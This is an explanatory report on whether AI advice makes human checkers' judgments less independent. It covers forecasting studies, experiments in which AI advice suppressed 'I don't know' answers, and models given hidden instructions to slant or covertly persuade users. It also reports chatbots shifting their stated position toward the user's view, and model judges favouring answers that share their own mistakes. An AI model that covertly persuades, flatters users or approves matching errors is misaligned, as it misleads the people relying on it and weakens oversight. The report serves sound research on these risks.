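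The second study asked whether people had moved towards the models. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the community's last forecast before November with its first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts did tend to move towards what the models later said (a correlation of 0.20). But the models' forecasts also tend to lie in the direction of the truth, and a community that follows the news moves that way on its own. Spiro therefore separated the two pulls:

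shift in forecast = constant + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The pull of the outcome was statistically clear, but the pull of the models was not. If the models' real pull were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least as large about 36% of the time. The estimate was also tiny. It implies that if the models' forecast was 20 points above the community's old one, it raised the community's forecast by half a point.

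This is weak evidence that the models had no pull. Spiro calculated that the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a pull of the size it estimated. The data are compatible with anything from a slight push away from the models to a pull of about 1.5 points for every 20 points of difference.

There are also good reasons to expect little influence on Metaculus in this period. The second forecast came only about two months after the launch, when people could consult the first ChatGPT but not the later models that Spiro used to measure the pull. Metaculus forecasters are experienced and care about their records. They were also much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to ignore the models' advice. On the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability (lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25), the community scored 0.084 and the best model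 0.161.

A further problem is that Spiro observed only the community's median forecast, not the individual forecasts behind it. Half the members could move closer together without shifting the median. Spiro tested for a loss of variance and found none, but the test measured how much the median varied from question to question, so it can't show whether people's forecasts had become more alike.

The third study has the most surprising result and the least data. Spiro sorted 259 questions into five subjects and calculated how far the models and the community overestimated events in each. The two patterns correlated at 0.87 before ChatGPT and at −0.28 afterwards. Spiro infers that the models learned biases people already had, and sees more danger in old errors becoming harder to correct than in new ones appearing. If someone with a common bias asked a model, the answer would confirm the bias,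 whereas a colleague might have disagreed.

The idea is plausible, but five data points are very few for a correlation. Much of the earlier correlation comes from technology, where both the community and the models overestimated events by about 25 points before ChatGPT. Without that subject, it falls from 0.87 to about 0.55. The later figure for technology is based on only eight questions, and the one for health on six. Spiro also used one set of model biases for both periods, although 199 of the 259 questions came from the earlier one. If several technologies unexpectedly failed to arrive in the earlier period, people and models would both appear to have overestimated technology, and the same surprises would not affect the later comparison. The drop from 0.87 to −0.28 may therefore be weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect.

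### How good the advisors are now

The models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* are out of date, and so is the large gap between them and the human crowd. Metaculus runs tournaments in which teams of automated forecasters (bots) compete with a team of ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots averaged −20, which means it typically gave the true outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026) reports the latest figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* as −0.26, a difference far too small to distinguish from a tie.

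The professionals are a demanding benchmark. According to Metaculus, in the spring tournament they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots worked in the last hour and a half. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with them, and that one scored slightly better than their median on questions drawn from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do today.

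Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but one of its arguments bears on whether people's judgments stay independent. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI that anchors on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. If so, everyone who consults it also takes on the market's mistakes.

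In early 2023, models gave forecasters advice that was less accurate than the crowd's forecasts, and careful forecasters learned to ignore it. The best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so it makes sense for nearly any individual to take their advice, and reliance on them will presumably rise. The crowd may well become more accurate too, but its accuracy will then depend more on a few systems being right.

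Most checkers would not use the best bots, which run several rounds of research and combine the forecasts of several models. The best of the bots that Metaculus built with one standard prompt finished 18th of 173 in the spring tournament. A reviewer who pastes a question into a chatbot is likely to get a forecast closer in quality to that bot's. These tournaments also provide little evidence about accuracy on a particular bridge file, where the answer may depend on which pier the inspector measured.

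### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Checkers can approve, reject, or say that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects that third response. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it was almost always wrong on these questions.

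In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed people answers it had given earlier, all of them wrong. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. Payment had at most a modest effect on how often people declined, and the effect was about the same with or without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that the increase would be smaller with AI. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question, payment raised the rate of declining from 32% to 41% without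 AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results, and unpaid participants declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

AI advice mostly replaced "I don't know" answers with errors. Among paid participants in the fourth experiment, people without AI were right 27% of the time, wrong 32% of the time, and declined to answer the rest of the time. With AI, they were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time. Since the share of right answers fell, the advice must also have led some people away from answers they would have got right by themselves. Average confidence still rose with AI, from 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants in the one experiment that measured it.

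Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this because the advice was bad, but that seems too strong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model fails. With equal gains and losses, answering pays off on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half, and someone who has found AI reliable before could reasonably expect better odds than that. The experiments do show that people couldn't tell when the questions were outside the area where the model is reliable, and that its answer removed the doubt that might have warned them. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The experiments also used small film details and ten-cent stakes, so the results may not carry over to decisions as serious as a demolition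 order.

The published results don't show whether the wrong answers matched, but the design makes overlap likely. From the second experiment on, each question had only three stored AI answers. Everyone who copied wrong advice on a question therefore gave one of at most three wrong answers, whereas people guessing alone could have named any colour.

A group can learn from its members' hesitation. Suppose the bridge panel sends a file back to the engineers whenever at least three of its eleven reviewers say they can't tell. Suppose also that the AI's advice on a hard file is wrong, and that each reviewer independently hesitates as often as the paid participants did in the fourth experiment. In that experiment, 41% declined to answer without AI and 8% with it. At those rates, the panel would send the file back 89% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with it. Real reviewers would not hesitate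 independently, because some people are more cautious than others and some files worry everybody, but the drop would still be large.

Abstentions also improve the vote. If only three of eleven reviewers understand the load figures, the other eight can abstain and leave the decision to those three. If the eight instead adopt an advisor's wrong answer, they outvote the three. The record then shows eight confident votes against three, and a later reader can't tell from it that the eight had been unsure.

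### Advised and unadvised checkers on the same cases

None of this research compares how correlated errors are among checkers who use a language model and among checkers who don't, on the same real cases. The argument about panels depends on that comparison. *Tool and Trainer?* comes closest, but it studies a specialised program rather than a language model. Spiro calls for a randomised experiment comparing forecasters with and without AI assistance.

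An institution could test whether AI advice makes its checkers' errors more alike by running a randomized trial on old cases whose correct answers are now known, such as scans that doctors later checked with a biopsy. It would randomly assign half of the checkers to see a model's advice and let everyone answer "can't tell". Researchers would then calculate the error correlation within each half. Hard cases raise the correlation in both halves, so the difference between the halves is the correlation that the advice added. Researchers would also need to measure the accuracy of majority votes in each half, because advice can make a panel more accurate even when it makes errors more correlated.

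The main difficulty is collecting enough cases that the model gets wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, 200 cases contain only about ten of its errors, and the answer depends mostly on how a panel performs on those ten. Researchers could include extra cases that the model gets wrong, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, and then weight the results by how often such cases occur in practice. Without the weighting, the experiment would show how people respond to bad advice but not whether the advisor does more harm than good.

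Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, propose a rougher test for current cases, where nobody yet knows the right answer. The test is to calculate how often independent advisers of a given accuracy would split, then look for panels that split less often. Easy questions and differences in ability can also make a panel agree, so the calculation has to allow for both. The votes alone can't show whether a unanimous panel is right, because its members could all be wrong.

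Checkers who already use a model every day could compromise the unadvised half of the experiment. They may consult the model on their phones or have picked up its patterns of reasoning. The experiment would therefore work best if run before checkers get the tool.

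## Whether a slanted model moves many people's opinions the same way

A trial on old cases works only if someone eventually learns the right answers, and many checks involve questions that have no right answer. Bridge reviewers who agree on the load figures and the cost still have to decide whether an old bridge is worth 40 million. The error count used in the earlier calculation about a compromised model can't reveal a slanted advisor on that question, but researchers can still measure whether people's opinions move, and in which direction.

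### Lost spread and a shifted average

Suppose each member of a large group names the most they would pay to save the bridge. The answers follow a bell curve with an average of 40 million and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 million. Half the group would therefore pay what the repair costs. If everyone then moves a fraction w of the way towards an advisor's figure,

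change in average = w × (advisor's figure − old average)

new standard deviation = (1 − w) × old standard deviation

Advice could also lower everyone's figure by the same amount, or push people further in the direction they already lean.

| What the advice does | Average | Standard deviation | Share who would pay 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Lowers every figure by 5 | 35 | 10 | 31% |
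| Moves everyone a quarter of the way to 40 | 40 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Moves everyone a quarter of the way to 20 | 35 | 7.5 | 25% |
| Moves everyone a quarter further from the average | 40 | 12.5 | 50% |

Opinions in the third row vary less than before, but nobody has changed sides. Almost a fifth of the people in the second row have changed sides, even though the group disagrees exactly as much as before. A study would miss the loss of variety if it measured only the average, and would miss the changes of side if it measured only the spread.

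In some experiments, researchers tell the model to argue for one fixed position, while in others they tell it to argue against whatever each participant believes. The second design shows how easily people change their minds, but such a model wouldn't push a divided group to one side.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a slanted writing assistant can change people's opinions on a public issue. Earlier studies had found that such an assistant may affect reviews of films and restaurants. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media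 is good and to the other that it is bad.

People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote unaided. Haste explains some of this, because the effect was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But people's opinions had also shifted when they were surveyed after writing. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, each toward its own side.

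Jakesch and colleagues report how many people gave each answer but don't test whether the spread of answers changed. In the unaided group, 35% said yes, 33% said no and the rest were undecided. The effect size implies that roughly 25% of the group with the favourable assistant still said no. That would leave the spread almost unchanged, as in the second row of the table. This is a rough estimate for a single question, and the researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

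Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. People who saw the suggestions ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect.

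The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people. Weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not change. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. These results are again averages, measured soon after the writing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model, used by enough people, could sway a whole population on a policy.

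### Talking to a slanted advisor

People who use a model to check something are more likely to ask it questions than to let it finish their sentences. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about as much the other way. Noticing the bias didn't protect participants, though those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

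The other task concerned obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Four in five participants began by asking the model what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved Democrats and Republicans by about the same amount, so it presumably shifted the average without changing the gap between them. On topics that conservatives usually support, it moved Democrats but had no clear effect on Republicans, most of whom already agreed with it, so there it probably narrowed the gap as well. Fisher and colleagues report average changes but didn't test the spread of opinions directly. The neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics, so a shared advisor can shift a group's opinions even if nobody slanted it on purpose.

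*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled people, with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

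The AI seems to have won mostly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, which is worrying for anyone trying to check them.

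Everyone who discussed a given proposal heard the same side, so these are shifts in the same direction, like those a slanted shared advisor would cause. The results are also averages, which don't directly show how spread out opinions were, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the proposal than among those who had agreed. Opinions may therefore have drawn closer together, although people who already agreed also had less room to move.

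Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in more natural conditions. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

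Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Their figures measure how far people moved, on average, away from their starting views. In an evenly split population, even the 21-point effect would leave the overall result about the same, because as many people would switch to one side as to the other. An estimate of what a model slanted to one side would do has to count only the people who disagree with it.

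### Why the effects differ so much

The open and covert conversations in the last experiment concerned the same policy, and people were randomly assigned to one or the other, so neither the topic nor their prior commitment to it can explain the difference between 1 point and 21. The obvious candidate is the amount of persuasion people received. The covert chatbot could address the policy only once the subject came up, while Hackenburg's AI held people's attention for a median of 14 minutes. Prior commitment may still explain part of the difference between studies, since Fisher and Jakesch chose topics on which people had weak or unsettled opinions.

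When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring about elections if the persuasion happens long before polling day, but less so about checkers, who may consult a model and vote on the same day.

Slanted writing suggestions seem to affect people differently from arguments. People encounter the suggestions while they are putting an opinion into words, whether they accept them or only read them. Williams-Ceci mentions the theory that people infer what they believe from what they have written. This might explain why the warnings failed, since knowing about the bias doesn't change what people have written.

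Warning people that a chatbot will try to persuade them has had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study, while merely labelling it as AI did little. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Removing the instruction to persuade didn't either, as long as the AI could still supply facts and counterarguments. Taking away the facts did weaken the effect. If that holds for policy questions, a slanted advisor could shift opinions without arguing, just by choosing which true facts to mention.

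People also defend their views less against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which some participants believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in disputing it. A reviewer might challenge a colleague's remark that old bridges aren't worth the money, but leave the same remark unchallenged when it comes from a model.

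*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. The covert experiment supports this claim for the general public. It is less clear whether the claim holds for checkers. A reviewer who asks a model whether a bridge is worth saving has raised the subject and is paying attention to the answer, so their exposure is closer to that in the open conversation experiment. But an ordinary assistant has no instructions to win the argument, so neither experiment is a close match.

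### What happens to the spread

Few experiments measure the spread of opinions, and the best of them didn't use slanted models. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with ordinary AI models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. It compared the results with earlier "deliberative polls" on the same 65 proposals, in which random samples of citizens read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts.

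On questions of American politics, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on a 0–10 scale after the AI chats about policy, but fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but hardly changed after the chats. The rise was not clearly different from that in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the result is better evidence that the chats failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart. Average opinions still moved in broadly the same direction as in the polls, which Hewitt and colleagues take as a sign that the models' influence was mostly good. A panel's average opinion can therefore move while its members disagree as much as ever.

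One reason for the lack of convergence may be that a chatbot doesn't take the same position with everyone. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an ordinary chat barely changed people's opinions, but the model's stated position moved a long way towards the user's. Eleven reviewers who consult such a model would each find some support for their own view. Such support could also reduce open disagreement without changing anyone's mind. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views expressed agreement more often in a later discussion with another person.

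AI can help people reach agreement when it is designed to. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system returns the statement that wins this simulated election, then revises it after the members criticise it.

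Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. In a representative British sample, separate groups also moved in the same direction on some topics. A shared mediator might therefore reduce the spread of opinion within each group and shift the average across all of them. The groups may have moved the same way because the better arguments won or because of how the model wrote its statements, and the reported results don't show which.

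Other studies suggest the same, though they did not test a shared slant. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that AI chatbots reduced polarization by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and the effect lasted a month. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral moved a group's extreme opinions towards the middle. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that political conversations with an AI could make people less sure of their views for up to 21 days, even when their positions didn't change. By contrast, wrong advice about facts had made people less willing to say "I don't know".

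The existing evidence shows quite clearly that a slanted model can shift a group's average opinion, but there is much less evidence on whether it makes people's opinions more alike. The missing experiment would give one group a slanted model and another group no model, ask both to make the same policy decision, and report both the average and the spread of their answers.

### A small shift in a close vote

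A shift that everyone shares doesn't cancel out when a group combines its members' votes, so even the covert effect could matter. Suppose a population is evenly split on whether to keep the bridge, and a random sample of its people vote on it. Everyone consults the same model, which is slanted against keeping the bridge, so it can only change the minds of the half who want to keep it. If 1% of them change sides, as in the covert experiment, support falls from 50% to 49.5%. If 21% do, as after the open conversation, it falls to 39.5%.

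| Number of voters | Chance that "keep" wins, no slant | After covert argument | After one open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| 1,001 | 50% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 10,001 | 50% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 100,001 | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The covert slant hardly affects the result in a panel of eleven, which depends far more on who happens to sit on the panel. In a large vote, those chance differences average out, but the slant remains. If the voters instead consulted many advisors with independent slants, half in each direction, about as many people would change sides one way as the other, and each side's chance of winning would stay close to 50% regardless of the number of voters.

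All this assumes that opinion is closely divided. If 60% of people wanted to keep the bridge, the covert slant would reduce their share only to 59.4%, while an open conversation with every voter would reduce it to about 47% and reverse the result. In a randomized trial like the one proposed earlier, researchers could detect such a shift without knowing the right answer by comparing how often the advised and unadvised halves vote to approve. Checking whether members still disagree would not reveal the shift, because a group that has moved from 50% to 49.5% is almost exactly as divided as before.

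## Whether consulting several AI models restores independent opinions

Eleven reviewers could consult models from rival companies instead of all using the same one, or one reviewer could ask several models before voting. Whether this protects the panel from shared errors depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong.

If models erred independently, consulting several would make majority decisions much more accurate. The earlier reviewers are right 70% of the time alone and adopt an advisor's answer 60% of the time. If every advisor is right 85% of the time, the majority of eleven reviewers who share one advisor is right in 86% of cases, compared with 92% without AI. The majority is right in 94% of cases if the reviewers are split among three models that err independently, and in about 99% if each reviewer uses a different one. Each reviewer is right 79% of the time in all three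 arrangements with AI, so the whole gain comes from advisors making different mistakes.

A simple way to add correlation is to suppose that with probability c all the models give one shared answer to a question, and otherwise they err independently. The error correlation between any two models is then c. The panel does better than it did without AI only if c is below about 0.26 with three models, or below about 0.5 with eleven.

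### How rival models come to share errors

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Rival firms collect many of the same pages, so a mistake that appears on many of them can reach all of the firms' models. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and usually also on people's choices between pairs of answers. Most firms want a similar kind of assistant, so this training tends to reward similar answers.

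Models also learn from one another, because some developers train new models on the answers of existing ones and the web now contains a lot of machine-written text. *Culture in the Code* (2026) mentions Jathan Sadowski's term for the result, "Habsburg AI". It also mentions an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data lost much of the variety in the original data.

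Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness of models' answers to pretraining, though many researchers have blamed fine-tuning. They studied open models whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. After the first round of fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, its repeated answers to an open-ended question already read like paraphrases of one another. Later training on preferences made them only slightly more alike.

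They then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none covered the five topics in the test. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the five. Adding a single example of the favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but five to seven copies did. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new favourite, but it strengthens an existing one much more easily. If this also holds for factual errors, which the experiment didn't test, firms that start from the same web pages will find it hard to train models that give different opinions.

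### How often they make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the largest comparison. It covered 349 models answering about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and 71 models answering about 14,000 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Some matching above those rates is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models.

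Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher if one of them was a standard deviation more accurate than average. Consulting the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than the number of companies suggests.

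Elliot Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for job openings. In a simulation, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them were presumably unsuited to the job. If each firm had instead chosen applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. When the firms competed to fill places, they made the best hires by using the latest models. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

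Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure has the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. If they agree in 91% instead, that is 9 percentage points more out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

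Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Someone who asks a second model to check the first one's answer may therefore get its approval because both make the same mistake.

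Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula from the start of this report, the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies.

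A majority vote among the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 67.5% for the average model. Kohli estimated that a vote among nine independent models would have been right about 94% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know which model is best might still reasonably prefer the vote to a single model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

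People did better on the same test. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of sentences. This comparison favours people because other people's labels defined the right answer. The models often reported a contradiction where most people saw none, which may reflect a stricter reading rather than a mistake. But on another test, where the right answers didn't depend on people's labels, the nine models were still equivalent to only about two independent ones.

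If the models that the bridge reviewers use were as alike as Kohli's, the simple calculation gives the following accuracy for the majority of eleven:

| Advisors | If models err independently | If their errors correlate at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| One shared model | 86% | 86% |
| Three models | 94% | 91% |
| Eleven models | 99% | 94% |

Using three rival models would undo most of the harm of sharing one, but the panel would be no better than it was without AI. Hedden and Raghavan offer shared ensembles as a defence of monoculture, but these have the same limit, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models.

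Rival models give much better protection against a compromised model. Suppose four of the eleven reviewers use a model that someone has slanted, and the other two models are right on the question. The majority is then right about 93% of the time, compared with 6% when everyone uses the slanted model. The protection fails if the slant reaches the other models, for example through web pages that every developer collects or because one developer trains on another's outputs.

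These studies of errors mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, today's models make fewer errors, but those errors are more correlated. Two models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.39, are both wrong on 17% of questions. If each is right 95% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on 3%.

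### Similar models or hard questions

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of this baseline, called the null model, can decide the result. Their argument is partly a criticism of the 2025 study of correlated errors, which Garg also worked on.

If the null model ignores question difficulty, AI models that merely fail on the same hard questions will seem to share faults. Similarly, the bridge reviewers' errors had a correlation of about 0.24 because the occasional file was misleading, even though no reviewer had influenced another.

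Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, it rates those questions as hard and the shared errors no longer count as excess correlation. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among them almost vanished, and it reappeared as the team added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

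Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models. But the questions people disagree about may not be the ones models tend to get wrong.

The cause of shared errors matters less for a panel's accuracy than how often they occur. If every model misreads the same bridge files, consulting three won't help on those files, whether the models are alike or the files are hard. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. A model built differently might avoid errors that come from the models' similarity, but it would probably also struggle with a file that misleads everyone. The cause also matters when comparing models with people, because people struggle with hard questions too. This is why the correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors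 was difficult to interpret.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and reached a conclusion between the two views. The models were similar, but varying the prompts produced some diversity. Reviewers who each write their own question may therefore stay slightly more independent than reviewers who all use the same one.

### When there is no single right answer

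A reviewer may also ask a model an open-ended question, such as what to look for in the file. Models that share defaults could then suggest the same few things. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured such defaults in 105 models, the newest from autumn 2026. It asked each model for one-word answers to 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

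Models that didn't give the favourite answer mostly gave the same runner-up. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. The favourites were not just the most common words, since "potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot" but accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human answers.

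Choosing an oak is not a mistake, so the census doesn't directly measure errors. But it suggests that asking a second or third model is a poor way to find possibilities the first one left out.

The best-known claim about open-ended answers is that each AI model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. It comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper describes these as falling into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

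Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. They found many more than two groups for every topic, and time was one of the least varied. But 80.5% of the metaphors about time used a river, as did 90.2% in a set of responses the original team shared with them. The answers are better described as one favourite and many rare alternatives than as two groups, but that is hardly more reassuring.

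Their more damaging criticism is that *Artificial Hivemind* used too weak a baseline. It used embeddings to measure how similar two answers to the same request were, and compared this with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will look alike compared with a metaphor and a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original paper's threshold for being alike. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter test.

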